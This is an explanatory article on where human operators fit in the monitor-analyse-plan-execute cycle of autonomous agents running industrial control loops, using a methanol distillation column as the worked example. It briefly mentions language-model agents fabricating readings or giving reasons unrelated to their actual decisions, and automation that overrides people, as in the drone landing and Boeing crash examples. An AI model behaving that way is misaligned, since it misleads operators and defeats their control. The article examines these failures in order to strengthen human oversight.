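# Human oversight of autonomous agents in industrial control loops: where people belong in the monitor, analyse, plan, execute cycle

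## Control loops, the MAPE-K cycle and the meaning of human oversight

Human oversight of industrial control means the arrangements by which people watch, approve, correct or stop the automatic systems that run equipment in factories, refineries, power grids and data centres. These systems work in loops. They measure something, compute a response, act on the equipment and measure again. Plants have used automatic loops since at least the 1930s, but autonomous agents now make some of the slower decisions that operators and engineers used to make. An autonomous agent is software that chooses and carries out control actions towards set goals without a person deciding each one. Where a person can still usefully step in depends on how a loop works and how fast it runs.

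### A single loop

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. In a column fed with methanol and water, the more volatile methanol rises as vapour and leaves at the top, while most of the water leaves at the bottom. Horizontal trays bring the rising vapour into contact with falling liquid, and a steam-heated exchanger at the base, called the reboiler, supplies the heat. The column and reboiler together are the process, the physical system under control. The Norwegian control engineer Sigurd Skogestad uses this separation in his course slides. In *Plantwide process control*, he allows at most 1 percent water in the methanol, the valuable product, and at most 5 percent methanol in the water.

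The goal is to control composition, but the plant usually measures temperature. LibreTexts' *Common Control Loops and Model for Temperature Control*, an online engineering textbook, explains that temperature sensors are cheaper and more reliable than composition analysers and respond faster. At a given pressure, liquid with more methanol boils at a lower temperature, so a thermometer on the right tray gives a fair indication of what is leaving the column. Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo recommend choosing a tray where the temperature is sensitive to composition.

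In the loop that holds this temperature, a sensor, such as a thermocouple, measures the temperature on the tray. The set point is the temperature the operators want there, say 90 °C. A controller compares the measurement with the set point and computes a correction, and an actuator, here the valve on the steam line, carries it out. A disturbance is anything other than the controller's commands that pushes the temperature away from 90 °C, such as a feed richer in methanol, a change in feed flow or dirt building up on the heating surface.

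The usual controller is a PID controller, named after the proportional, integral and derivative terms in its formula. If e is the set point minus the measurement, the valve signal u is

u = K × (e + (1/T₁) × ∫e dt + T₂ × de/dt)

where K, T₁ and T₂ are numbers that an engineer tunes. Suppose the tray has cooled to 88 °C, so that e is 2. The proportional term opens the steam valve by an amount that grows with the error. The integral term keeps opening it for as long as any error remains, and the derivative term responds to how quickly the error is changing. Nothing in the formula refers to methanol, the price of steam or the safety of the column. People settled all of that when they chose the tray, the valve, the set point and the three tuning numbers.

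### The layers of a plant

A chemical plant may have thousands of measurements and loops. Designers keep this manageable by arranging decisions in layers according to speed. The table below lists typical time scales from Skogestad's article in the trade magazine Control Global (2011). The examples apply these time scales to the methanol column, and the match to the Purdue levels, explained later, is approximate.

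| Layer | Time scale | A decision for the methanol column | Nearest Purdue level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory control | Seconds | How far to open the steam valve | 1 to 2 |
| Supervisory control | Minutes | What tray temperature to hold | 2 |
| Local optimisation | An hour | How pure to make the water | 2 to 3 |
| Site-wide optimisation | A day | How much feed this column should take | 3 |
| Scheduling | Weeks | What to produce, and when | 3 to 4 |

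Each layer sends its decisions down as set points for the layer below. The regulatory layer consists mostly of PID loops. In the supervisory layer, many refineries and petrochemical plants use model predictive control (MPC). MPC software uses a model of the process to forecast how temperatures and flows will respond over the coming minutes, then searches for the moves that minimise an objective function, typically the squared distance from the set points plus a penalty for large moves. The optimisation layers minimise a monetary cost, which Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, writes as J = p_F·F − p_P·P + p_Q·Q. This is the price of the feed times its flow, minus the value of the product, plus the cost of energy.

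Protection is separate from this stack. An interlock is simple fixed logic that blocks or forces an action when a limit is crossed, for instance by shutting the steam valve when column pressure is too high. A safety instrumented system is a separate automatic system that brings the process to a safe state when a dangerous limit is reached. Protection has to act as fast as the hazard develops. A turbine that suddenly loses its load can overspeed within seconds, which is too fast for any layer that waits for an operator.

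The gaps in speed between layers have a mathematical reason. If a lower loop approaches a new set point exponentially with time constant τ₂, it covers the fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ₂) of the distance in time t, which is 63 percent after one time constant and 98 percent after four. The lower loop is therefore effectively finished on the timescale of an upper loop that is at least four times slower. The same minimum ratio prevents oscillation when two such loops are nested. Their combined motion follows from the roots of τ₁τ₂s² + τ₁s + 1 = 0, where τ₁ is the upper loop's time constant, and these roots are real only if τ₁ is at least 4τ₂. Skogestad recommends a ratio between 4 and 10, and warns that at about 3 or less neighbouring layers start to resonate.

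Many columns have a fast steam-flow loop underneath the temperature loop. If the steam-flow loop has a time constant of 10 seconds, the temperature loop should have one of 40 to 100 seconds. If the temperature loop's is 100 seconds, a supervisory controller above it should have one of roughly 7 to 17 minutes. The same arithmetic applies when the upper layer is a person. An operator who adjusts the temperature set point every half minute is reacting to movements that the loop has not completed, and may well make them worse.

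Skogestad notes that people often make the decisions above the regulatory layer, and that industrial plants usually have no automatic optimisation layer. An agent added to a plant will therefore often take over work a person was doing, while the PID loops underneath continue as before.

The Purdue model describes the same plant by its equipment and networks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Australian Cyber Security Centre use it in guidance they wrote with partner agencies on AI in operational technology, the computing that runs physical equipment. They place sensors and actuators at Level 0 and local controllers at Level 1. Level 2 holds the supervisory systems and operator screens for a line or process, including the distributed control system (DCS), which runs the plant's control loops and gives operators their screens and alarms. Level 3 covers the whole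 site, including the databases that store plant history, and Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks.

Purdue levels do not correspond exactly to speed layers. Regulatory and supervisory control often run in the same DCS, so a loop that acts in seconds and one that acts in minutes may share a level. An agent's placement at Level 2 therefore shows which machines and networks it can reach, but not whether anyone has time to check what it does.

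### The MAPE-K cycle

The standard description of a self-managing system comes from computing. In October 2001, IBM warned in a manifesto that software was becoming too complex for people to install, configure and maintain. It proposed "autonomic computing", named after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious attention. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes a managed element, such as a server or database, coupled to an autonomic manager that monitors, analyses, plans and executes using a shared store of knowledge. The cycle later became known by the initials MAPE-K.

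IBM wanted to free people from routine work and saw hands-on administration as one source of failure. In *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, Ganek and Corbi attributed about 40 percent of computer outages to operator error. They blamed the complexity of the systems and the pressure to decide within seconds, not poor training. The MAPE-K diagram has no box for a person, although IBM expected people to hand over decisions gradually, starting with software that only gave advice.

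Monitoring collects data and puts it into usable form. IBM's *Autonomic Computing* (2004), a set of lecture slides, describes the output of this step as situations that need analysis. Analysis determines whether anything has to change. Planning works out the change, and execution carries it out through effectors, IBM's word for actuators. In another lecture, IBM applied the scheme to a surge in web traffic, with a forecaster doing the analysis, a performance model doing the planning, and a controller changing the number of active servers.

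Knowledge contains whatever the four functions share: a model of the system, its history, and the goals and limits that people have set. In *An Architectural Approach to Autonomic Computing*, White, Hanson and colleagues at IBM describe several ways to express those goals: action policies, which prescribe a response to a condition; goal policies, which name a result and leave the means open; and utility functions, which rank all possible states. The column has a counterpart for each. "If the tray falls below 85 °C, cut the feed by 5 percent" is an action policy, "keep methanol in the water below 5 percent" is a goal, and Skogestad's cost J is a utility function with its sign reversed. The further a plant moves from action policies towards utility functions, the more of the decision its people leave to the software, and the more depends on whether they wrote the goal down correctly. Utility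 functions are especially hard to write because, as Huebscher and McCann (2008) point out in *A survey of Autonomic Computing*, someone has to put a number on every aspect that influences the choice.

Now suppose that the feed to the column becomes richer in methanol. More methanol reaches the lower trays and the temperature there falls. The PID loop opens the steam valve, and if the change is small, nothing else needs to happen. If the change is large, the valve is soon almost fully open. The loop has no other way to raise the temperature, so a slower cycle needs to act.

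In the monitor phase, the software gathers tray temperatures, column pressure, steam flow and valve position. It corrects the temperature for pressure, since a change in pressure moves the boiling point even when the composition stays the same. LibreTexts gives a linear correction, which takes the measured temperature and subtracts a factor times the pressure's deviation from a reference value.

*Analyse.* The valve could be almost fully open for several reasons. If steam flow has risen along with the valve opening, the column is probably taking more heat, which fits a richer feed. If steam flow has hardly changed, deposits in the reboiler are more likely. A thermometer that reads too low would also cause the valve to open, and would overheat the column. A neighbouring tray temperature or a laboratory sample could reveal the error.

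*Plan.* The plant could reduce the feed. It could return less liquid to the top of the column, which saves steam but lets more water into the methanol. Or it could allow more methanol in the water, up to the 5 percent limit. The knowledge store supplies the constraints: the capacity of the reboiler and condenser, the maximum temperature, and the vapour flow at which the column floods because rising vapour stops the liquid from draining.

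In the execute step, the software writes a lower feed set point to the DCS, and the feed loop moves the valve. In advisory mode, the agent would only recommend the new value and an operator would enter it. Monitoring then shows whether the tray warms up again, and an engineer may add the episode to the plant's records or correct the model.

An operator could carry out every one of these steps, and in many plants does.

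### Where the cycle fits a plant badly

A plant contains many nested cycles. IBM's architects also imagined large numbers of autonomic managers, but expected them to find each other and negotiate over services, whereas each layer in a refinery follows set points from the layer above. In the lowest layer, the four functions are hard to tell apart. A PID controller monitors, analyses, plans and executes in one line of arithmetic, repeated without pause, so it never produces a separate plan for a person to review. Only in the slower layers are the functions separate enough for a person to work between them.

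IBM's examples are also mostly repairs that end once the system has installed an upgrade, replaced a failed component or added a server. A plant needs continuous control because disturbances never stop. An MPC system computes a sequence of future moves, applies the first, and then recomputes the sequence from fresh measurements. An operator who took three minutes to approve such a plan might approve one the software had already discarded. Computing has a mild version of this problem. Huebscher and McCann describe how a manager whose internal model lags behind events can send out a plan for an overloaded server after the overload has passed. In a plant, the lag also has physical causes, including the delay before a control action shows up in the measurements.

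The most serious mismatch is that reversing a control action in a plant may not undo its effects. In Kephart and Chess's example, an upgrade introduces five new software modules, tests find faulty output in three of them a few minutes later, and the system immediately goes back to the old version. A distillation column can go back to its old set points, but the product it spoiled in the meantime stays spoiled until someone distils it again, and vapour that has left through a relief valve can't be recovered.

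Some processes do not return to their earlier state even when their earlier settings are restored. LibreTexts gives the example of a reactor whose reaction gives off heat. Heat removal rises in a straight line with temperature while heat generation follows a curve, and the two cross at three points. The middle crossing is unstable because, just above it, the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling removes it, so the temperature climbs towards a much hotter state. Restoring the earlier cooling-water setting at that point may not bring the temperature back down.

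Software engineers partly address this problem by trying each change on a model before making it. As Huebscher and McCann rightly note, the guarantee holds only if the model correctly mirrors the system. Process models are simplifications, and the different layers commonly use different ones. A simulated trial can catch many bad plans, but it will miss any error that is also in the simulator.

MAPE-K is still useful because it separates the jobs of watching, diagnosing, choosing and acting, and a person may be good at one and bad at another. But it is a poor guide to timing, which has to be based on the industrial process being controlled.

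### What an autonomous agent adds

A conventional controller already acts without human approval. The PID loop on the column may move its valve thousands of times a day, but nobody would call it an agent in any interesting sense, because engineers fixed what it measures, what it moves and how the measurement determines the move. MPC can choose among many possible moves, but engineers still supply the model, the limits and the objective function. With an agent, more of how measurements lead to actions is learned in training or worked out during operation. The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC defines AI agents as software that can process data, make decisions and initiate autonomous actions using AI models, a definition that covers two technologies with little in common.

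A reinforcement-learning controller is a function, today usually a neural network, trained to earn a high score. During training, the software tries actions in a simulator or learns from recorded plant data. It receives a number called the reward after each step and shifts towards actions that lead to larger totals. For the column, the reward might add the value of good methanol and subtract the cost of steam. The trained controller takes in measurements and puts out set points or valve positions at regular intervals, much as MPC does. When something looks wrong, an engineer can read an MPC system's model and limits, but the equivalent information in a trained network is spread over its weights and is hard to read.

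Skogestad doubts that machine learning suits process control at all. He argues that it needs too much data and that a plant can only use it after the process has been running. Training in a simulator partly solves this, since a simulator can exist before the plant does. But somebody has to build an accurate simulator and keep it accurate, and the cost of such models is one of the main reasons he gives for preferring simple loops.

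A language-model agent combines a large language model, a network trained on text that produces text in response to instructions, with software tools that let it query data or send commands. Unlike a PID loop, it can read an alarm list, a shift log and a maintenance record, propose that the reboiler is fouled, and write a plan for dealing with it. Designers usually build some randomness into these models, so the same alarm list can produce two different plans. The models can also fabricate plausible readings or events. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control environments. Better models will fabricate less, but a plant would still have to allow for answers that vary and take time to produce.

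The same agencies expect predictive machine learning mainly at Purdue Levels 0 to 3, and language models at Levels 4 and 5, where they would use data exported from the plant. This division matches the speed of the work fairly well, but it also means that overseers face different tasks. The reinforcement-learning controller outputs numbers at a steady rate without explaining them, while the language-model agent gives reasons for its proposals. Those reasons are easy to read, but they may be wrong or have little to do with how the model arrived at its proposal.

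### The vocabulary of oversight

With a human in the loop, the agent waits for a person's decision before acting. The agent on the methanol column proposes to cut the feed by 5 percent and waits for the operator to agree. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene. In the same example, the agent cuts the feed at once, and the operator sees the new value on the screen and can change it back.

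CISA and ASD's ACSC use "human in the loop" more loosely, to mean involving operators and engineers in decisions. Their usage includes designs that bring in a person in response to a safety threshold or a conflicting sensor reading. Under the narrower definition used here, such a design has a human in the loop only for actions that stop and wait for that person.

An approval gate holds a proposed action until a person accepts it. A plant can gate only some actions, for example by letting the agent adjust the tray temperature by up to one degree but requiring a signature for anything larger. A veto window reverses the default. The agent announces that it will reduce the feed in ten minutes and does so unless the operator blocks it. If the operator is busy with an alarm elsewhere, the approval gate holds the change and the veto window lets it through. Which is safer depends on whether acting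 or waiting does more harm. For a column close to flooding, acting may be safer.

In an override, a person replaces or cancels a machine's action. For example, an operator switches the temperature controller to manual and sets the steam valve to 40 percent open, regardless of the agent's command. Control engineers also use "override control" to describe an automatic selector switching a valve from one controller to another at a limit. In what follows, "override" refers only to action by a person.

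IBM's architecture and a plant's needs differ most on overrides. In the design by White and colleagues, a component that receives an order first checks the sender's authority against its own policies, and it resolves conflicting orders itself. The sender "may expect, but not assume" that the order will be carried out. This is a reasonable protection against bad requests between web services, but an operator who overrides the control of a steam valve must be able to assume it will be.

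## Where published designs place people in the cycle

IBM's engineers came up with two ways to describe systems in which people still did part of the work. One is a series of maturity levels that a whole organisation moves up through. The other divides up the cycle's functions, so that people can delegate some and keep the rest.

### Handing over the cycle

Ganek and Corbi describe five levels of automation. At the basic level, skilled staff set up, monitor and replace each machine separately. At the managed level, tools gather data from many machines onto fewer consoles, but staff still analyse the data and act on it. At the predictive level, software correlates the data and recommends actions, which staff approve and start. At the adaptive level, the software takes the actions itself, and staff check the results against agreed service targets. At the autonomic level, business policies govern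 the system, and people monitor the business results or change the objectives.

For the methanol column, the managed level corresponds to an ordinary DCS screen, the predictive level to advisory mode and the adaptive level to closed-loop mode. At the autonomic level, people would set the prices and limits in the cost J and leave the rest to the agent.

The step from predictive to adaptive matters most for oversight, because after it nobody sees each action before it happens. Ganek and Corbi expected organisations to take this step as the technology improved and people grew more comfortable with its advice. Comfort is a weak test, since people can also grow comfortable because they have stopped checking. The benchmarks for the five levels include repair times and customer satisfaction, but not how often staff catch a bad recommendation. The gains listed for the predictive level include a shorter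 approval cycle and less dependence on deep skills. A refinery should be wary of both, since someone who approves faster and knows less is less likely to catch the software's mistakes.

The ladder treats the cycle as a single block, but *Sharing System Management Responsibility with an Autonomic Manager* (Britton, Butler and colleagues, 2007) describes a design that lets administrators switch on only some of the four functions. It is an IBM patent application that builds on the company's 2005 blueprint for autonomic computing. With monitoring alone, the software detects a symptom and posts a notice on a console. In another example, one program monitors, an administrator analyses the symptoms and writes a change plan, and a second program executes it. On the column, software might detect that the steam valve is almost fully open while the tray is still cold. An engineer would conclude that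 the reboiler is fouled and choose a lower feed rate, and software would then reduce the feed in small steps.

Even after delegating all four functions, the administrator can review the symptoms, the plans and their outcomes, and take back part of the work. In one example from Britton and colleagues, the administrator takes back events that need human pattern recognition, and the software then adds their response to its knowledge. In another, the administrator requires the software to present its plans before executing them, which adds an approval step between plan and execute.

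An IBM speaker had already described this pattern of delegating, overseeing and taking back control in a 2004 UMBC ebiquity talk, *Establishing a Flexible Balance Between Humans and Autonomic Managers*. The speaker treated closing the loop and widening the scope of management, from single components to whole business services, as separate directions of progress. A plant could likewise extend an agent's advice from one column to the whole site without letting the agent write any set points.

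To make these handovers easy, Britton and colleagues define a "manual manager", a person together with a console that has the same connections as the software. The equipment cannot distinguish between the two, so work can pass from one to the other without rewiring. This is convenient for servers, but a plant's control system must identify the source of each command so that it can give the operator priority and investigators can reconstruct an incident. The application also allows an autonomic manager to manage a manual one, so software could assign work to people.

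### How much authority at each stage

Delegating a function to software doesn't settle how much the software decides. An agent that "does the planning" might list five possible feed rates, recommend one or pick one. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) address this by setting a separate level of automation for each of four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. On the column, software could collect all the data and suggest a diagnosis, leave the choice of feed rate to the operator, and then carry out the change on its own. They propose choosing the levels first by their effect on the operator's workload, awareness, complacency and skills, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

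The scale of authority is older. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators. It runs from level 1, where the computer gives no help, to level 10, where it decides everything and ignores the person. The levels around approval and veto, in the wording that became standard in 2000, are roughly these:

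| Level | What the computer does | Matching arrangement | On the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one action | Advisory mode | The agent recommends a 5 percent feed cut and the operator enters it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval gate | The agent cuts the feed once the operator accepts |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Veto window | The agent cuts the feed in ten minutes unless the operator blocks it |
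| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Human on the loop | The agent cuts the feed and reports it |

At level 8 the computer informs the person only when asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. An operator might still have an override at those levels, but would often have no reason to use it.

The steps between levels are not equal, although the numbering suggests they are. Between levels 5 and 6, an operator's silence changes from refusal to consent. IBM's predictive level fits 4 or 5 and its adaptive level fits 7 or above, so IBM's maturity levels skip the veto window at level 6. The scale also suits decisions and actions better than data acquisition and analysis, because operators don't veto sensor readings. For those two earlier stages, it makes more sense to ask whether the software only displays the data, highlights some of it, or hides what it classifies as unimportant.

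The four stages correspond only loosely to monitor, analyse, plan and execute. Britton and colleagues include filtering and correlating data in monitoring, while Parasuraman and colleagues would treat much of that as analysis. For example, software might hide forty alarms because it has traced them to one failed pump. IBM's definition counts this as monitoring, so a manager who has agreed to "leave monitoring to the machine" has also let it determine which alarms the operator sees. IBM's analysis stage ends with a judgement on whether anything has to change, which the four-stage model treats as part of the decision.

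The plan stage also matches decision selection only loosely, because a MAPE-K planner constructs a course of action, whereas decision selection means choosing between alternatives. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a study of a dynamic control task, uses a rival scheme that separates monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Separating generation from selection is useful for oversight because an operator who picks from three feed rates never sees a fourth that the software left out. Neither scheme has an equivalent of the knowledge component (the K) in MAPE-K.

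These models are more useful as a vocabulary than as a way to predict what operators will do. In a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

### When the software calls on a person

In the designs described so far, a person decides what to delegate. In *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Cámara, Moreno and Garlan instead consider software that decides when to involve a person. They distinguish three roles for that person. As a sensor, the person supplies information that instruments cannot easily collect, such as an operator's report that the reboiler sounds wrong. As a decision-maker, the person helps choose the response. As an effector, the person carries it out, for example by opening a valve that has no motor. The sensor role belongs to the monitor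 and analyse stages, the decision-maker role to plan, and the effector role to execute.

Their detailed work concerns the effector. Their example is industrial software that collects data from sensors on wind and solar equipment. When new devices overload the computers that read them, the system has to add another computer. An automatic procedure does this quickly but can connect only the new devices to it. A human operator takes longer but can also move existing devices between computers, which makes better use of them all. The system therefore has to trade speed against better use of the computers.

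To make that comparison, Cámara and colleagues describe the operator by opportunity, willingness and capability. Opportunity covers the preconditions, such as being at the right site. Willingness is whether the person will attempt the task, and capability is how likely they are to do it properly, given their training and experience. The operator, the software and its surroundings are combined in a stochastic multiplayer game, a mathematical model in which several players make choices and chance affects the results. A program can then calculate what each strategy is likely to achieve.

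In a simplified example, an operator on site attempts the task 90 percent of the time and succeeds in 95 percent of attempts, so the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 percent. If the automatic procedure always works and a failed attempt by the operator gains nothing, asking the operator is worthwhile only if the manual result is worth at least 17 percent more than the automatic one, and this threshold rises with delay.

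This model is a sensible way to decide whom to send to a wind farm, but it is poorly suited to oversight. In a plant, refusing a wrong instruction may be the most useful thing an operator does. The model can only record this refusal as low willingness, which counts against involving the operator next time.

### Sharing every stage

*Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) adds features for people at every stage of the cycle. The resulting design, MAPE-K-HMT, is named after human-machine teaming, in which people and machines work as partners. In the monitoring stage, the software tracks the person as well as the equipment, recording the person's directions, workload and response times through screens, hand-held controllers and possibly eye-trackers. In the analysis stage, people see continuously updated displays of current and past behaviour,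 because a static snapshot is out of date within seconds.

In planning, the person can change the goals or take over a task. The software can also plan changes to how it interacts with the person, such as sending fewer alerts when the person starts responding more slowly. In execution, the person and the software each carry out parts of the plan, sometimes together. The knowledge store also holds models for passing information between them.

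The extensions serve eight "teaming factors" from earlier work by McDermott and colleagues. Observability lets people see what the machine is doing, and predictability lets them anticipate what it will do next. Directing attention means alerting people to critical problems. Solution exploration gives both partners several views of the problem and its possible solutions. Adaptability is the ability to handle the unexpected. The other three factors concern coordination. Directability lets a person redirect the machine's work, calibrated trust requires indicators of how reliable the machine is in the current conditions, and common ground is a shared understanding of the situation and the aims.

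Cleland-Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a system of rescue drones. A drone has found someone in a river and could drop a flotation device. The drone and its human partner decide together what to do, rather than the drone waiting for instructions or starting the delivery and leaving a person to cancel it. They take into account that a rescue boat may be about to arrive and that the drop could get in its way.

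"Jointly" leaves open the hard question of who decides when the partners disagree or one of them doesn't respond. The drone's request for help shows one way to handle silence. When its vision software detects a possible victim but rates the detection as unreliable, the drone asks a person to confirm or reject the sighting on video. If nobody answers within a set waiting period, the system logs the person's failure to respond and returns responsibility to the drone. Letting the approval gate expire this way may be right over a river, because the drone can't help a victim while it hovers waiting for an answer. But the detection is still as unreliable as it was when the drone asked for help. On the column, the same rule would let an agent act on a suspect thermometer reading because the operator was on the telephone. A plant would do better to choose a default for each action, such as holding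 the feed steady when nobody answers.

Disagreement between a person and an autonomous system can turn into what Cleland-Huang and colleagues call a tug-of-war. Their most serious examples are the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which an automatic system acting on a wrong reading kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. In a milder example, reflections from the water disturb a drone's altitude readings and trigger an automatic landing. A person orders the drone to climb, but it then resumes control and starts landing again. As a simple remedy, they suggest detecting such cycles and restricting the drone's autonomy until the person restores it. This gives the person final control, but only after the conflict has occurred at least once.

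Another of their models disables buttons for actions that currently make no sense, such as viewing video from a camera that is off. This reduces clutter, though plant operators would want to keep the stop button enabled in case the model is wrong about the situation.

### Explaining past actions and steering the next ones

Before correcting an agent, an operator has to find out why it acted. The rescue drones fill in a short template with an event, a response and a reason, for example misty weather, a descent of 8 metres and limited visibility. This may be enough to explain one action, but it will not reveal a repeated mistake, such as one an agent has made every night for a month.

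In *History-Aware Explanations*, Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues add a layer to MAPE-K that keeps a history of the system's decisions. A filter collects sensor readings from the monitor stage, the information behind decisions from the analyse stage, and the system's intended actions from the plan stage. It stores them in a temporal graph database, which records connections between items and how they change over time. The records link each decision to the goals and observations behind it and show whether a person or the software made it. Users can search the history for patterns and read the results as text or plots.

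Users can also act on what they find. At the plan stage, they can change the priorities among the goals or the settings of the decision algorithm. At the execute stage, they can select a particular action. An engineer on the column might look for every time the agent cut the feed even though steam flow had hardly changed, notice that it was giving too much weight to the price of steam, and correct the weight. This fixes all decisions of that kind, so the engineer does not have to override them one by one.

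How far to trust such an explanation depends on the agent. A record of readings, goals and choices explains a decision well if the software computed the decision from those quantities. For a language-model agent, the database might hold only the model's stated reasons, which are weaker evidence.

Parra-Ullauri and colleagues make the full set of steering controls available only when the user meets conditions for opportunity, willingness and capability. This is reasonable for changing goal weights, because a plant would not want an untrained visitor to change them. But an operator who needs to stop an action, for example by closing a steam valve, should not first have to meet the software's criteria for a capable user.

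### Are four stages too coarse?

In *Software Self-adaptation and Industry*, de Lemos partly blames MAPE-K itself for industry's slow adoption of self-adaptive software. De Lemos argues that every software system has its own peculiarities and that the four stages leave out the details that make a solution work. Analysis, for instance, may include testing a new configuration or checking a mathematical model of it, and those activities may need to adapt as well. The four stages have also encouraged engineers to build large, monolithic controllers. De Lemos prefers a set of small ones, each for a specific service, that engineers can rearrange.

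Part of this argument is weaker for industrial plants than for software. De Lemos says there are no generic solutions because software has nothing like physical laws. Industrial processes, such as those in a distillation column, obey conservation of mass and energy, which is why PID and MPC work on thousands of them.

The complaint about missing detail is harder to answer. It also applies to oversight, although de Lemos does not make that connection. "A person approves the plan" could refer to one valve movement, a set point for the next hour or a policy for the next month. "A person does the analysis" could mean spotting a faulty thermometer, diagnosing a fouled reboiler or forecasting tomorrow's feed, and someone good at spotting faulty thermometers might be hopeless at forecasting. The four stages also don't specify how long the person has to respond, what the screen should show or what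 happens if nobody answers.

The stages of the cycle show where to attach the person. In the patent application, symptoms pass from monitoring to analysis and a change plan passes from planning to execution, and an engineer can put a console at either point. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues used the stages in the same way, drawing explanations from monitor, analyse and plan and attaching the controls to plan and execute. Small, rearrangeable controllers would make this harder, because each has its own connections and the place where a person could step in might move. The method also works only if the software has these boundaries between stages. Like a PID loop, a neural network that turns measurements directly into valve positions has no separate plan, so its designers must either add a stage that produces one or put the person's limits around the whole network.

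### What has been tried with people

Surveys of the field mostly find that published designs leave people out. A 2019 literature review by Bencomo and colleagues, cited by Cleland-Huang and colleagues, found that the models inside self-adaptive systems mainly describe software structure and goals and hardly ever cover user interaction or people's awareness of the situation. Cámara and colleagues compared nine earlier approaches with five requirements, including the ability to represent uncertainty, delays and human behaviour, and found that none met all five. *Human-Machine Teaming with small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment* (Cleland-Huang, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) found that work on people in MAPE-K loops had mostly involved monitoring their behaviour, notifying them or using their input to trigger a change.

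There is even less evidence from trials. IBM's maturity levels and patent application describe arrangements without testing them on staff. The wind and solar example represents the operator as a set of probabilities. One expert in self-adaptive systems validated the explanation layer on a case study in managing data servers. The expert was able to extract explanations and steer the system, but that is little evidence of how an operator would do on a night shift. The 2022 teaming paper did not cover testing, but by 2024 Cleland-Huang and colleagues had nine models and had deployed several of them in a simulator or with real drones and teams of several users. Those deployments come closest to plant conditions because people had to keep up with physical machines, but none of these case studies put operators in charge of a chemical process.

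The table sets out what each design gives a person to do.

| Design | Monitor | Analyse | Plan | Execute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganek and Corbi, predictive level | Leaves it to software | Leaves it to software | Approves a recommendation | Starts the action |
| Ganek and Corbi, adaptive level | Leaves it to software | Leaves it to software | Sets service targets | Checks the results |
| Britton and colleagues, partial delegation | Receives symptoms from software | Diagnoses the problem | Writes the change plan | Delegates it, but can take it back |
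| Parasuraman and colleagues | Shares data collection, to a level set for this stage | Shares interpretation, to a separate level | Chooses, approves, vetoes or is told afterwards | Acts by hand or lets the machine act |
| Cámara and colleagues | Reports what instruments miss | Judges whether something is wrong | Helps to choose the response | Carries out the task |
| Cleland-Huang and colleagues, teaming | Supplies observations while software tracks workload | Studies live and past behaviour | Changes goals or takes over a task | Acts alongside the machine |
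| Parra-Ullauri and colleagues | Searches past readings | Examines the basis of decisions | Changes priorities or settings | Selects a particular action |

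## How much time the process leaves for a person

None of these designs specifies how much time a person has. An engineer who has to write a change plan for the methanol column may have an hour or thirty seconds, depending on what has gone wrong.

### The time budget

The limit is the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of companies that use industrial equipment, takes its definition from the international standard IEC 61508-2. It is the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event, if the safety function does nothing. A person can prevent the event only if

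detection + waiting for attention + understanding + deciding + acting + process response < process safety time

Detection lasts until an alarm or a reading reveals the fault. Waiting follows if the operator is busy with something else. Process response is the time the equipment needs to start recovering after somebody acts. It includes the dead time, which is the delay between a control action and the first measurable response to it. Training and better screens can shorten the stages between detection and process response, but not process response itself.

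Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate the time available by dividing a distance by a speed:

process safety time = (value at the hazard − value at the alarm) / rate of change

Akintoye and Harrow measure time from the alarm, whereas in the standard it starts at the fault, so their figure leaves out the time taken to detect the fault. They tried the method on a xylene column whose pressure is normally 0.6 bar above atmospheric. The alarm is at 0.9 bar and the design limit at 5.3. For an operator to have 20 minutes after the alarm, the pressure could rise by no more than 0.22 bar a minute on average. When they simulated a blocked outlet at the top of the column, the pressure rose faster. They found that an overheating compressor and a draining column base also left too little time, and concluded that an alarm would not be an effective safety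 layer in any of the three cases.

A worksheet from the Process Improvement Institute (2026) describes a slower hazard. A plant feeds liquid from large storage spheres through high-pressure pumps to a vaporiser, and the flow fails if a sphere runs low. After the low-level alarm, operators have more than 60 minutes to switch to another sphere.

*Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, describes a much faster case. Spray water cools steam before it enters a pipe designed for 280 °C. In a simulation where all the spray water is lost, the steam reaches 280 °C after 44 seconds and the pipe wall reaches it after 6 minutes 56 seconds. The table shows a time budget for both cases. The times for waiting, understanding, deciding, acting and process response are illustrative assumptions, and in the second case they are generous to the operator.

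| Step | Low level in a sphere | Loss of spray water |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | None, since the clock starts at the alarm | 44 s |
| Waiting for attention | 5 min | 2 min |
| Understanding | 10 min | 3 min |
| Deciding | 5 min | 1 min |
| Acting | 15 min | 2 min |
| Process response | 5 min | 1 min |
| Total | 40 min | 9 min 44 s |
| Time available | More than 60 min | 6 min 56 s |

The steam system therefore needs an automatic trip. Its engineers chose to delay the trip by five minutes, which leaves 1 minute 12 seconds for it to work. An operator might restore the spray water during the delay, but the pipe's safety shouldn't depend on that.

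Even though the operator had an hour to respond, the reviewers of the spheres called the response only a "possible" protection layer, provided the operator was quick enough. They also wanted it written into a trouble-shooting guide. They gave no credit to a second level indication and alarm, because it was part of the cause they were guarding against. Likewise, if an agent and the operator's alarm both depend on one faulty level transmitter, the operator will get no warning of the agent's mistake.

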